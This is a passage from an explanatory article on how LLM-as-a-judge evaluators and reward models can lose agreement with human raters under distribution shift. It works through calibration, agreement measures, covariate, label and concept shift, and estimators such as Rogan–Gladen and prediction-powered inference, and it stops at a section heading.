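# Distribution shift in automatic evaluators: whether scores learned on synthetic dialogues hold for real users, new topics and low-resource languages

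## How automatic evaluators are built, and what can change when they are moved

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores text in place of a person. Chatbot firms use evaluators to decide whether a new version answers better than the old one, and researchers use them to rank language models. Most evaluators are now large language models, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. Zheng and colleagues coined the name in 2023, when they found that models such as GPT-4 matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, according to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026). LLM judges have since become the dominant way to evaluate many kinds of generated text, though mostly in English.

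An automatic evaluator is built, or at least checked, using human ratings from one setting, the source. It is then used in another setting, the target, where users may write differently, ask about other things or speak another language. Statisticians call such a difference distribution shift. Using the evaluator this way assumes that its scores match human judgment in the target as well as they did in the source. A score of 4 out of 5 might match what people think in the source but be a full point too generous in the target, and the score alone would give no sign of the error.

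### Where the human ratings go in

Some scoring needs no judgment and can be done with ordinary code. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support agent handling a refund. Code can check that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. To judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly, the guide uses a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria.

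In an invented example of the same kind, a customer tells a software firm that it has charged her twice this month. The assistant asks for her invoice number, asks again because she sends the wrong one, finds the duplicate charge and promises a refund without naming a date. A rater (a person who scores text) reads the transcript and gives it 3 out of 5. The assistant solved the problem, but slowly, and the customer still doesn't know when she will get her money back.

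The simplest LLM judge is an off-the-shelf model that is given the transcript, the rubric and the permitted answers in a prompt and returns a score. The developer can use that score directly or calculate an expected score from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. If the model puts 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, its top answer is 4 and its expected score is 4.2. The developer can also prompt the model to score each criterion separately or to choose the better of two answers. None of these methods uses human ratings of the conversations, which are needed only if the developer chooses to check the judge against people afterwards.

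Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, describe the usual ways to fine-tune a judge that compares two answers, all of which use examples with a known correct verdict. That verdict may come from a rater or, in mathematics, from an answer key. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger "teacher" model writes explanations and verdicts, the developer keeps the responses with correct verdicts, and the judge learns to imitate them. Direct preference optimization also uses the responses with wrong verdicts, as examples of what to avoid. Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher, by rewarding the judge whenever its verdict is correct.

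A reward model also learns from comparisons, but it outputs a bare score, which developers then use to train or select another model's answers. The chip company Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a typical construction: a 72-billion-parameter language model with a small layer on top that produces one number, trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt of which people preferred one. The training objective is the Bradley–Terry model, in which answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b) satisfy

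P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The probability depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding 10 to both scores leaves it unchanged. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because training never compares answers to different prompts. A reward of 7 on the billing complaint and 5 on some other conversation therefore does not necessarily mean that the first went better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

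The third route leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its scores. Suppose the software firm has 200 old conversations that both raters and the judge have scored (a calibration set), and raters gave an average of 3.3 to the conversations the judge scored 4. A calibration model can be as simple as a rule that turns a 4 into a 3.3. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) favour a rule that matches distributions. If a 4 is at the 70th percentile of the judge's scores, the rule replaces it with the score at the 70th percentile of the raters' scores. More elaborate versions, such as LLM-Rubric, feed a judge's answers to several questions into a small neural network that predicts each individual rater's score.

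Correction of this kind works well within a single dataset. Across five datasets and four judges, Subasic and colleagues found that 14 of 17 methods significantly improved on the raw scores. But they tested each method on items from the dataset that had supplied the ratings, and the choice of dataset affected success more than anything else they varied. A rule like "4 means 3.3" may therefore not hold on other datasets.

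### Measuring agreement

Root-mean-squared error (RMSE) measures how far the evaluator's scores are from the rater's. It is the square root of the average squared difference across texts, so it is expressed in points on the rating scale, and large misses weigh more than small ones. Mean absolute error averages the absolute differences without squaring them.

Pearson correlation measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. For evaluator scores x and rater scores y with means x̄ and ȳ,

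r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

which runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting the means removes any constant offset, and the division removes any stretching of the scale. Rank correlation goes further and keeps only the order: Spearman's ρ is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, while Kendall's τ takes the pairs of texts that evaluator and rater order the same way, subtracts the pairs they order oppositely, and divides by the number of pairs.

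Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the answer that the rater or the answer key prefers, so random guessing scores 50%. Many evaluators tend to pick the answer in a particular position, either first or second. Singh and colleagues therefore use consistent accuracy, which accounts for this order effect.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement on labels such as pass and fail, corrected for chance. It is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of texts to which both sides give the same label, and p_e is the share that would match by luck alone, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs, and report that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.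 With two equally common verdicts, correcting for chance would only lower 85% agreement to a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, since Norman and colleagues leave human ties out of the raw figure but apparently not out of kappa.

These measures can give completely different results. Suppose a rater scores five answers from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark, and two evaluators score the same answers.

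| | Scores for the five answers | Mean | RMSE | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the rater's order | Kappa, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Evaluator A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8.0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Evaluator B | 5.2, 4.9, 5.0, 4.8, 5.1 | 5.0 | 1.46 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 40% | 0 |

Evaluator A orders the answers perfectly but passes every one. Evaluator B has the right average and half of A's error, but it orders the answers worse than chance. A would suit a firm choosing between two versions of its assistant, while B would suit one that only wants to report average satisfaction, at least until the mix of good and bad conversations changes. Neither is useful for deciding which answers pass.

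Real judges show both patterns. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, two substitute judges were more lenient than the main one by a roughly constant amount and ranked the competing models in nearly the same order (Spearman 0.92 and 0.94). An offset like that cancels when two models are compared, but an error that differs between the things being compared does not. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of program listings, each consisting of a raw listing and a version tidied up by a language model. The two ranked the listings similarly (Spearman 0.77), but the improvement from raw to tidied was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. The disagreement came almost entirely from the raw listings. With only one rater, we can't tell whether the judge or the human was wrong, but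 the rank correlation alone would not have revealed the problem.

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. On its 1–4 satisfaction scale, giving every real conversation the same average score produced an RMSE of 0.82, lower than the 0.90 produced by a prompted judge's expected score, although a constant score cannot rank conversations.

Calibration can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot correct a wrong ranking if the rule never maps a higher score below a lower one, because such a rule cannot reverse the order of two texts. In the experiments by Subasic and colleagues, the median Spearman correlation with raters was 0.494 both before and after correction. Evaluator A can therefore be calibrated with a few rated examples, but Evaluator B needs to be replaced.

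Raters also disagree, which limits how closely any evaluator can match them. In MA-Bench, the mean kappa between two experts was 0.43, so a kappa of 0.5 between a judge and the experts' majority verdict is respectable.

### Changing one thing at a time

Go back to the customer with the double charge, and to the firm's rule that the judge's 4 means 3.3.

If the firm had fitted its rule on synthetic dialogues, in which a language model writes both the customer's and the assistant's messages, the rule might not hold for real customers, who write differently. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write wordier and more readable messages than real ones, make fewer grammatical errors and give the chatbot much more positive feedback. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also found simulated users too verbose and too polite. For example, a simulated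 customer sends the correct invoice number in a complete sentence and ends with warm thanks, and the judge may have treated those thanks as a sign of success. A real customer who closes the window without a word gives no such sign, so a judge's score of 4 may no longer correspond to 3.3.

The same customer might also raise a new topic, such as whether the refund affects a tax deduction she has already claimed. If the underlying model can't answer this correctly, the evaluator can still give a 4 to a courteous but wrong reply.

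The responses can also change while the questions stay the same, as when a firm installs a newer model whose mistakes are harder to spot because its prose is longer and more fluent. Singh and colleagues formalise the distinction between these shifts by treating a pairwise judge's input as one draw from a distribution of questions and two from a distribution of responses, so that an experimenter can change either distribution while keeping the other fixed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tentatively suggests that it matters who or what wrote the text being judged. Its main judge correlated with blind human graders at 0.76 on 30 solutions written by people, some of them with AI help, and at 0.64 on 15 written by language models. The second sample is very small, but on a stricter test of whether a judge could replace a human grader, all six judges tried did worse on machine-written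 solutions.

The evaluator can also cause the answering system to shift. Once the firm starts tuning its assistant to get 4s and 5s, the assistant's answers drift towards whatever the evaluator scores highly. Hashemi and colleagues list this among the threats to their method, along with new topics and new user populations.

If the whole conversation is translated into Yoruba, the judge model may understand it less well, or the assistant's answers may have different faults from the ones they have in English. Hashemi and colleagues point out both problems for languages with little digital text. The second can make the firm's rule unreliable even if the judge understands Yoruba perfectly.

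Finally, the rater can change while the transcript stays the same. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model can stand in for a human rater, using conversations from a chatbot-safety dataset whose raters fall into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the comparison used the whole pool of raters, but three of them failed for Latinx raters. The rater's role also matters. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outsiders who read a conversation disagree considerably with the user who had it about how satisfying it was. Even users in the same role can disagree. Dou and colleagues had two people work with the same assistant on the same document topic, and their ratings of the interaction were more than one point apart (out of ten) in 41.9% of cases.

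The question raters are asked to decide can also change. MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred, while JudgeBench, another of the sets Norman and colleagues used, records which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Some of that difference is noise, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are close together, but the judge that best predicts experts' preferences is clearly not always the best at identifying correct answers.

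Statisticians call such a change covariate shift when the texts change, label shift when the share of good texts changes, and concept shift when the meaning of the evaluator's score changes. In practice, these shifts occur together. When a firm goes from synthetic dialogues to live customers, the writing changes, and often the rater does too, from an outsider reading a transcript to, say, a customer who wanted a refund.

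### Why use synthetic dialogues at all

The first reason to build an evaluator on synthetic conversations is that they cost less than real ones. Dou and colleagues paid 107 crowdworkers about $10,000 to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. Each conversation took more than 20 minutes and cost about $11. Simulated users cost less than 3% of that. Developers save this money repeatedly, because every new assistant needs new conversations. It is also hard to bring back the same pool of people to keep ratings comparable from year to year. A firm can also have a model write the dialogues and people rate them. Hashemi and colleagues trained their evaluator this way because people rate conversations faster when they don't have to hold them first.

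A conversational agent has no customers before launch, and Anthropic notes that tests of such agents often need a second language model to play the user.

Real conversations can also be hard to obtain. Hashemi and colleagues wanted to study help with enterprise software, but these conversations usually belong to the company that runs the system or are private to the user, and experimental access to a live system is even harder for outsiders to get. The researchers built their own assistants instead. A company that owns its system has the transcripts, but privacy rules may forbid it to show them to raters. If so, it also can't use real conversations to check whether an evaluator built on synthetic ones still works.

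## What can be inferred without human ratings from the target

A firm that can't get human ratings for its live conversations can still run its judge on all of them, and it has rated conversations from the source. Whether this is enough to infer how people in the target would rate the live conversations depends on what has changed between source and target.

### The three kinds of shift

Let x be the text of a conversation, y a rater's verdict on it (1 for good, 0 for bad) and j the judge's verdict on the same text. P_S and P_T denote probabilities in the source and the target.

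Covariate shift means that the texts change, but any given text would still get the same human verdict:

P_T(x) ≠ P_S(x), but P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x).

For example, raters would have given a real customer's terse conversation the same verdict if it had turned up in the source.

Label shift means that the share of good texts changes, but the judge treats good texts and bad texts as it did before:

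P_T(y) ≠ P_S(y), but P_T(j | y) = P_S(j | y).

*Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) gives a medical example. Deaths in hospital and deaths in the community may have different mixes of causes, but a given cause is likely to produce similar symptoms in both places. Similarly, a new version of the firm's assistant could make the same kinds of mistakes as the old one, but more often. Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, use a stricter definition, in which the whole distributions of good texts and of bad texts both stay the same. Because the judge is given only the text, this implies the condition above.

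Two numbers describe how the judge treats good and bad texts. Sensitivity, s = P(j = 1 | y = 1), is the share of good conversations that it passes. Specificity, c = P(j = 0 | y = 0), is the share of bad conversations that it fails. Label shift leaves both alone, while concept shift changes at least one of them:

P_T(j | y) ≠ P_S(j | y).

This can happen because people in the target have different standards, so the same text gets a different human verdict. Tenzer and colleagues use "concept shift" only for this case, with the mix of texts held fixed. But the judge's error rates can also change because the texts do, so a covariate shift in the texts can cause a concept shift in the scores. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of rude answers but only 50% of polite, wrong ones. If the bad answers in the source are half rude and half polite, its specificity there is 0.7. If all the bad answers in the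 target are polite, its specificity falls to 0.5, even though the human raters' standards are the same.

Something similar may happen when judges assess AI agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-browsing runs with expert labels. Three judges identified 84–88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the set, but only 18–48% of those in the longest third. The analysis does not show that length itself caused the drop. Still, judges would apparently miss successful runs much more often for an agent that takes more steps to finish a job.

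### Two worlds with the same data

Covariate shift can be detected without any ratings by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If the classifier beats chance on texts it was not trained on, the two sets differ. Comparing texts in this way cannot detect a change in what people think of them.

Suppose the software firm launches its assistant in a new language. Its judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 in the source, and it passes 630 of the first 900 conversations in the target. In World A, both rates stay the same. In World B, customers in the new market have learned that a refund promised without a date never arrives, so 150 conversations that are good in World A are bad.

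| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations | 600 | 450 |
| Good conversations the judge passes | 540 | 405 |
| Bad conversations | 300 | 450 |
| Bad conversations the judge passes | 90 | 225 |
| All conversations the judge passes | 630 | 630 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| True share of good conversations | 67% | 50% |

The 900 texts, the judge's verdicts and the source ratings are identical in both worlds. So is anything the firm could compute from them, such as the judge's average confidence or the distance between source and target texts. The firm therefore cannot determine which world it is in from these data, whatever method it uses and however many more unrated conversations it collects.

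The possible range is much wider than 50% to 67%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, point out that the judge's verdicts alone can never rule out that it passes good and bad texts equally often, in which case any true share from 0 to 100% fits the data. They also prove that a 95% confidence interval that is valid whatever the judge's errors are must run from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. Asking the judge the same question several times doesn't help, because the proof covers any set of verdicts. Assuming that good texts pass at least as often as bad ones doesn't help either, because the two rates could still be equal.

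Work on ordinary classifiers reached similar conclusions earlier. According to *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can distinguish between two cases that differ only in how the target is labelled. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) concludes that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target can be estimated if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the source data and the target texts, leave just one possible P_T(y | x). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise concludes that, without target labels, useful guarantees for every class require a restriction on P_T(y | x).

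Many methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, some of them using agreement among several evaluators, and they often work in experiments. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) argues that anyone who uses such a method implicitly assumes that whatever made it work in those experiments will also hold for the next shift. In practice, users therefore have to choose which assumption to make.

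### Importance weighting

If the shift is purely a covariate shift, the firm can reuse its source ratings by giving more weight to the kinds of text that are more common in the target. Let g(x, y) be whatever the firm wants to average, such as the human verdict itself or the gap between human and judge. Then

E_T[g] = Σ P_T(x) P_T(y | x) g(x, y)

= Σ P_S(x) · (P_T(x) / P_S(x)) · P_S(y | x) g(x, y)

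= E_S[w(x) g(x, y)], where w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x).

The second line multiplies and divides by P_S(x), and it replaces P_T(y | x) with P_S(y | x), which is the covariate-shift assumption.

Suppose half of the source conversations are short and half are long, and raters approve of 80% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. In the target, 68% are short. Short conversations then get a weight of 0.68 / 0.5 = 1.36, and long ones get 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. The estimated share of target conversations that raters would approve of is 0.5 × 1.36 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61.

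Real texts differ in more than length, so their weights can't be calculated by counting how often each text occurs. The weights come instead from the classifier that tells source texts from target texts. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a text a probability d of coming from the target, that text's weight is d / (1 − d).

The estimate of 0.61 assumes covariate shift. The same data are also compatible with label shift, in which good and bad conversations are each as likely to be short as they were in the source. There, 80% of good conversations and 20% of bad ones were short. For 68% of all target conversations to be short, the share t of good ones must satisfy 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.68, which gives t = 0.80. The firm can't tell from its data whether 61% or 80% is right. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* makes the same comparison between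 covariate and label shift to show that no single method works for every kind of shift.

Even when the assumption holds, the source may contain too few texts of a kind that is common in the target. Suppose 4 of the firm's 200 rated conversations are about tax deductions, but half of its target conversations are. Each of the four gets a weight of 25, and each of the others gets about 0.5. The usual effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is then about 16, so the 200 ratings are worth roughly as much as 16 ratings from the target. One careless rating among the four would move the estimate by 12.5 percentage points.

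If the source has no conversations about tax, P_S(x) is zero for those texts, so the weight is infinite and there are no source conversations to apply it to. The firm can still estimate the share of good conversations in the part of the target that has counterparts in the source. In the rest, the true share could be anything from 0 to 1. Ameur and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, the overall rate can only be narrowed to an interval as wide as the fraction of the target that has no counterparts. In their example, 20% of an agent's runs had no counterpart, and the interval ran from 0.445 to 0.645. The true success rate was 0.525. Extrapolating from the short runs that did have counterparts gave 0.431, which is below the interval.

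A change of language is the extreme case, because no Yoruba conversation has a counterpart in an English source. The uncovered share is therefore 100%, and the interval runs from 0 to 1. An analyst can restore the overlap by comparing conversations only on features that exist in both languages, such as topic and length. But this assumes that language makes no difference for a given topic and length, and whether it does is what the firm wanted to find out.

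### Correcting a pass rate

Label shift calls for a different remedy, and an old one. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen wanted to know how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect screening test. A judge that passes or fails conversations poses the same problem. If the true share of good conversations is t, the judge passes a share

p = s t + (1 − c)(1 − t),

where the first term counts the good conversations it passes and the second the bad ones it passes by mistake. Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

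t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

It works only if s + c is greater than 1, which means that the judge passes good conversations more often than bad ones.

Prediction-powered inference is simpler. It takes the judge's pass rate in the target and adds the average difference in the calibration set, calculated as the human verdict minus the judge's verdict. If the calibration set is a random sample from the target, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. If the calibration set comes from somewhere else, the estimate can be biased.

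Suppose a judge passes 90% of good conversations (s = 0.9) and fails 70% of bad ones (c = 0.7) in both settings, and the true share of good conversations is 0.8 in the source and 0.4 in the target. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the target conversations. The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true share, (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.40. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.56, which is too high, because it adds only the 0.02 difference between the human approval rate (0.80) and the judge's pass rate (0.78) in the source.

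*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how closely prediction-powered inference and Rogan–Gladen are related. Both can start from the human average in the calibration set, 0.80, and adjust it by the change in the judge's pass rate, 0.54 − 0.78 = −0.24. Prediction-powered inference adds that change without scaling it. But when s + c − 1 = 0.6, the judge's pass rate moves by only 60% of any real change in quality, so the true change was −0.24 / 0.6 = −0.40. Dividing the adjustment by s + c − 1 turns prediction-powered inference into Rogan–Gladen.

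*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of estimating the true share and explains what must stay the same between source and target for each to work. The last two columns of the table show them applied to the example above and to World B, where specificity has fallen to 0.5 and the true share is 0.50.

| Estimator | What it assumes | Label shift (truth 0.40) | World B (truth 0.50) |
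|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | Equals the true share in the target | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Human average in the calibration set | Same share of good texts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Same gaps between human and judge | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Conditional calibration | Same P(y \| j) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Same P(j \| y) | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Conditional calibration measures what share of the source conversations were really good among those the judge passed (92%) and among those it failed (36%), then applies these figures to the target. A rule such as "the judge's 4 means 3.3" works in much the same way. If the target has a larger share of bad conversations, the rule can be inaccurate even when the judge rates good and bad conversations exactly as it did in the source, because a larger share of the 4s will be mistakes.

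Lee and colleagues tested the five estimators under shift in a simulation. They held the true share in the target at 0.5, varied it in the calibration set from 0.25 to 0.75, and kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. The three other estimators that use the calibration set were biased whenever its true share differed from the target's, and the raw pass rate was biased regardless of the calibration set's share.

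They also used real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated win rates for six chatbots, each time using a random 10% of the votes for calibration and the rest as the target. The correction reduced the bias for all six, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials. But a random split gives both parts the same distribution, so this experiment doesn't test the correction under shift. The evidence on shift comes from the simulation, which assumed a stable judge.

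Lee and colleagues call the correction "unbiased under distribution shift", but they acknowledge that this assumes sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the share of good texts changes. They name response length, style and the type of prompt as things that could break the assumption. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen-type corrections with prediction-powered inference, but leaves robustness to shift for future work, including when a model moves to new cultural or geographic contexts.

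The correction also magnifies noise. Suppose the firm estimates s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 from 100 good and 100 bad conversations, and the judge has scored so many target conversations that p is known exactly. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected estimate of 0.40 a margin of error of about ±0.10. Rating 200 random target conversations directly would give about ±0.07 and would need no assumption about the judge. In their analysis, calibrating a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity works better than using the same number of ratings on the target only if both exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

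For ratings on a scale, the same method replaces s and c with a table of how often the judge gives each score to conversations at each true quality level. A five-point scale has 20 separate error rates to estimate, and all of them have to stay the same in the target.

### When the judge's error rates change

In World B, the old figures no longer hold. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 of the conversations, and correcting with the old figures gives (0.70 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.67, when only half of the conversations are good. Although the firm did the calculation correctly, its estimate is 17 points too high, barely better than the raw pass rate, which is 20 points too high.

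Ameur and colleagues derive the error exactly. With a true share t in the target, Rogan–Gladen misses it by

[t (s_T − s_S) + (1 − t)(c_S − c_T)] / (s_S + c_S − 1).

In World B the error is (0 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.17. Because of the denominator, the same drop in specificity causes a larger error when the judge is weaker to begin with. If specificity had fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, also a drop of 0.2, the error would have been 0.5 and the corrected estimate would have been 100% good. The two terms in the numerator can also cancel. If half of the conversations are good and the judge loses 0.2 of both sensitivity and specificity, the estimate stays correct by luck.

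Comparing two systems is safer only if the judge has the same error rates on both. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95. If both figures hold for the old and new versions of a product, the measured difference between the versions is 0.85 times the true difference, so dividing by 0.85 recovers the true difference. If the figures differ between versions, no single factor can correct the measured difference.

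In MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key, Fiedler found a case where correcting a judge's verdicts made their error larger. The judge, Mistral Large, read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the correction treated the correct Gemma answers that the judge had failed to pass as wrong. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal in ranking.

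Fiedler recommends checking whether s + c − 1 differs between the systems before sharing calibration data. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the shared correction still put Qwen 9 points ahead with high confidence, although the two models were practically tied. The check also needs ratings for both systems, so a firm with no ratings from the target can't use it.

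Adding more judge calls is not a general solution. Ameur and colleagues note that a majority vote over repeated calls makes the judge more accurate on texts it usually gets right but less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. The bias can be positive or negative.

It is better to let the error rates depend on the text. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group, and then averaging over the groups in the proportions found in the target. This combines Rogan–Gladen with importance weighting, and it would fix the earlier example of rude and polite answers if the firm thought to separate them. However, it needs many ratings. Ameur and colleagues simulated agent runs in 48 groups, defined by length, task type and tool use, and required at least five rated successes and five rated failures per group. With 600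 ratings, the groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of the target. With 4,800, they covered 80%, and the average error was still 7.7 points.

No amount of grouping would help the firm in World B, because the judge's errors changed there as a result of a change in people's standards, and nothing in the text shows that change. If the source and target are in different languages, the firm also has no rated group for the new language, and comparisons with native speakers suggest that judges' error rates vary between languages.

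### Bounding the error rates

A firm that doesn't trust its old figures for sensitivity and specificity may still be willing to say that the judge is not worse than some minimum. Suppose it assumes that s is at least a and c is at least b. The judge passes at least a share a of the good conversations, so p ≥ a t. It passes at most all of the good conversations and a share 1 − b of the bad ones, so p ≤ t + (1 − t)(1 − b). Rearranging gives the interval that Chen and colleagues derive:

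(p + b − 1) / b ≤ t ≤ p / a,

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. They prove that for a pass/fail judge nobody can narrow this interval without further assumptions.

The interval is often very wide. In World B, where p = 0.70, a firm that assumes a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a specificity of at least 0.4 can conclude only that between 25% and 88% of its conversations are good. Even if its assumed minimums equalled the judge's true values, 0.9 and 0.5, the interval would be 40% to 78%, because the firm couldn't rule out a more accurate judge. If it used the old figures, 0.9 and 0.7, as minimums, the interval would narrow to 57% to 78% but exclude the true value of 50%. The interval is only as reliable as the assumed minimums, and evidence for those has to come from outside the unrated target data.

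Two other methods show the effect of uncertainty about the judge, even without any shift. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) certify that a system's failure rate is below some limit, with at most a 5% chance of certifying one that isn't. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human ratings, then tighten the test to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose the limit is 20%, the judge has scored 10,000 conversations, and it fails 70% of bad conversations and 10% of good ones. A firm that knew these rates exactly could certify a system if the judge failed fewer than about 21% of its conversations, equivalent to a true failure rate of 19%. If the firm had to estimate the rates from 100 rated conversations, 20 of them bad, the cut-off would drop to about 16%, equivalent to a true failure rate of only 11%. A system with a true failure rate of 15%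 would then usually not be certified, even though it is under the limit. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "oracle gap".

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of that precision with constrained maximum likelihood. Their method looks for the failure rate and judge error rates that make the observed data most probable. The data are a few conversations with both human and judge verdicts and many with only the judge's verdict. The method considers only error rates within a plausible range, which comes from the human ratings. On sets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without these limits. A version that handled the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by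 up to about 30%.

These gains come from less noise, and they don't carry over to a new setting. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the human ratings come from the same system as the unrated conversations, and the researchers leave transferring error rates between tasks to future work. Their analysis shows that if the method fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, the estimate stays biased however much data arrives, while its variance keeps shrinking. A firm that added more conversations would therefore become more confident in a wrong number. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from a wrong estimate of how often the judge marks good conversations as failures, since nearly all conversations are good.

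The intervals shrink much faster once people rate a modest random sample from the target. In the simulation with 48 groups, Ameur and colleagues had raters check a random 12% of the target runs and combined their verdicts with predictions for the rest. The average error was about 2 points, and the method didn't assume that the judge behaves as it did in the source. A firm whose privacy rules bar raters from seeing its transcripts can't do this, so it has to either accept the wide intervals or make an assumption about the judge that it can't test with its own data.

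## Evaluators fitted on synthetic dialogues and tested on human ones

To test whether an evaluator transfers from synthetic dialogues to human ones, researchers need human ratings of both. They fit the evaluator to the ratings of synthetic dialogues, freeze it, run it on conversations that people held themselves, and compare its scores with the ratings those people gave. Few published studies do all of this. The most direct test so far is by Hashemi and colleagues, who used LLM-Rubric.

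### How LLM-Rubric works

LLM-Rubric starts from nine multiple-choice questions about a conversation. One is how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4. The other eight are narrower and cover whether the assistant sounds like an intelligent human, whether the sources it retrieved could answer the user's questions, how many of its claims have citations, whether the citations support the claims, whether better sources were available, how much the assistant repeats itself, whether its answers could have been shorter, and whether the number of turns suited the problem.

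Raters answer all nine questions. So does the judge, GPT-3.5, which gets each question in a separate prompt so that one answer cannot influence another. LLM-Rubric records the probability that the judge gives to every permitted answer, and a small neural network takes all these probabilities, x, and predicts how a particular rater a will answer question i:

z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

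P(rater a's answer to question i) = softmax((Vᵢ + Vᵢᵃ)[1; z₂]).

Here [1; x] is the list x with a 1 in front, which lets each layer add a constant. The function σ makes the network nonlinear, and softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities. The predicted rating is the expected score under those probabilities.

The weights W₁, W₂ and Vᵢ are the same for all raters, while those with a superscript a belong to one rater. Suppose two raters both find the conversation about the double charge slow. One gives it a 3, and the other, who rarely goes above 2, gives it a 2. The shared weights can capture that slow conversations get lower ratings. The second rater's own weights can capture that she marks everything a point lower and that she cares more than others about, say, citations. In the data that Hashemi and colleagues collected, raters did use the four-point scale very differently, so no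 single score could have matched them all.

### The move to human dialogues

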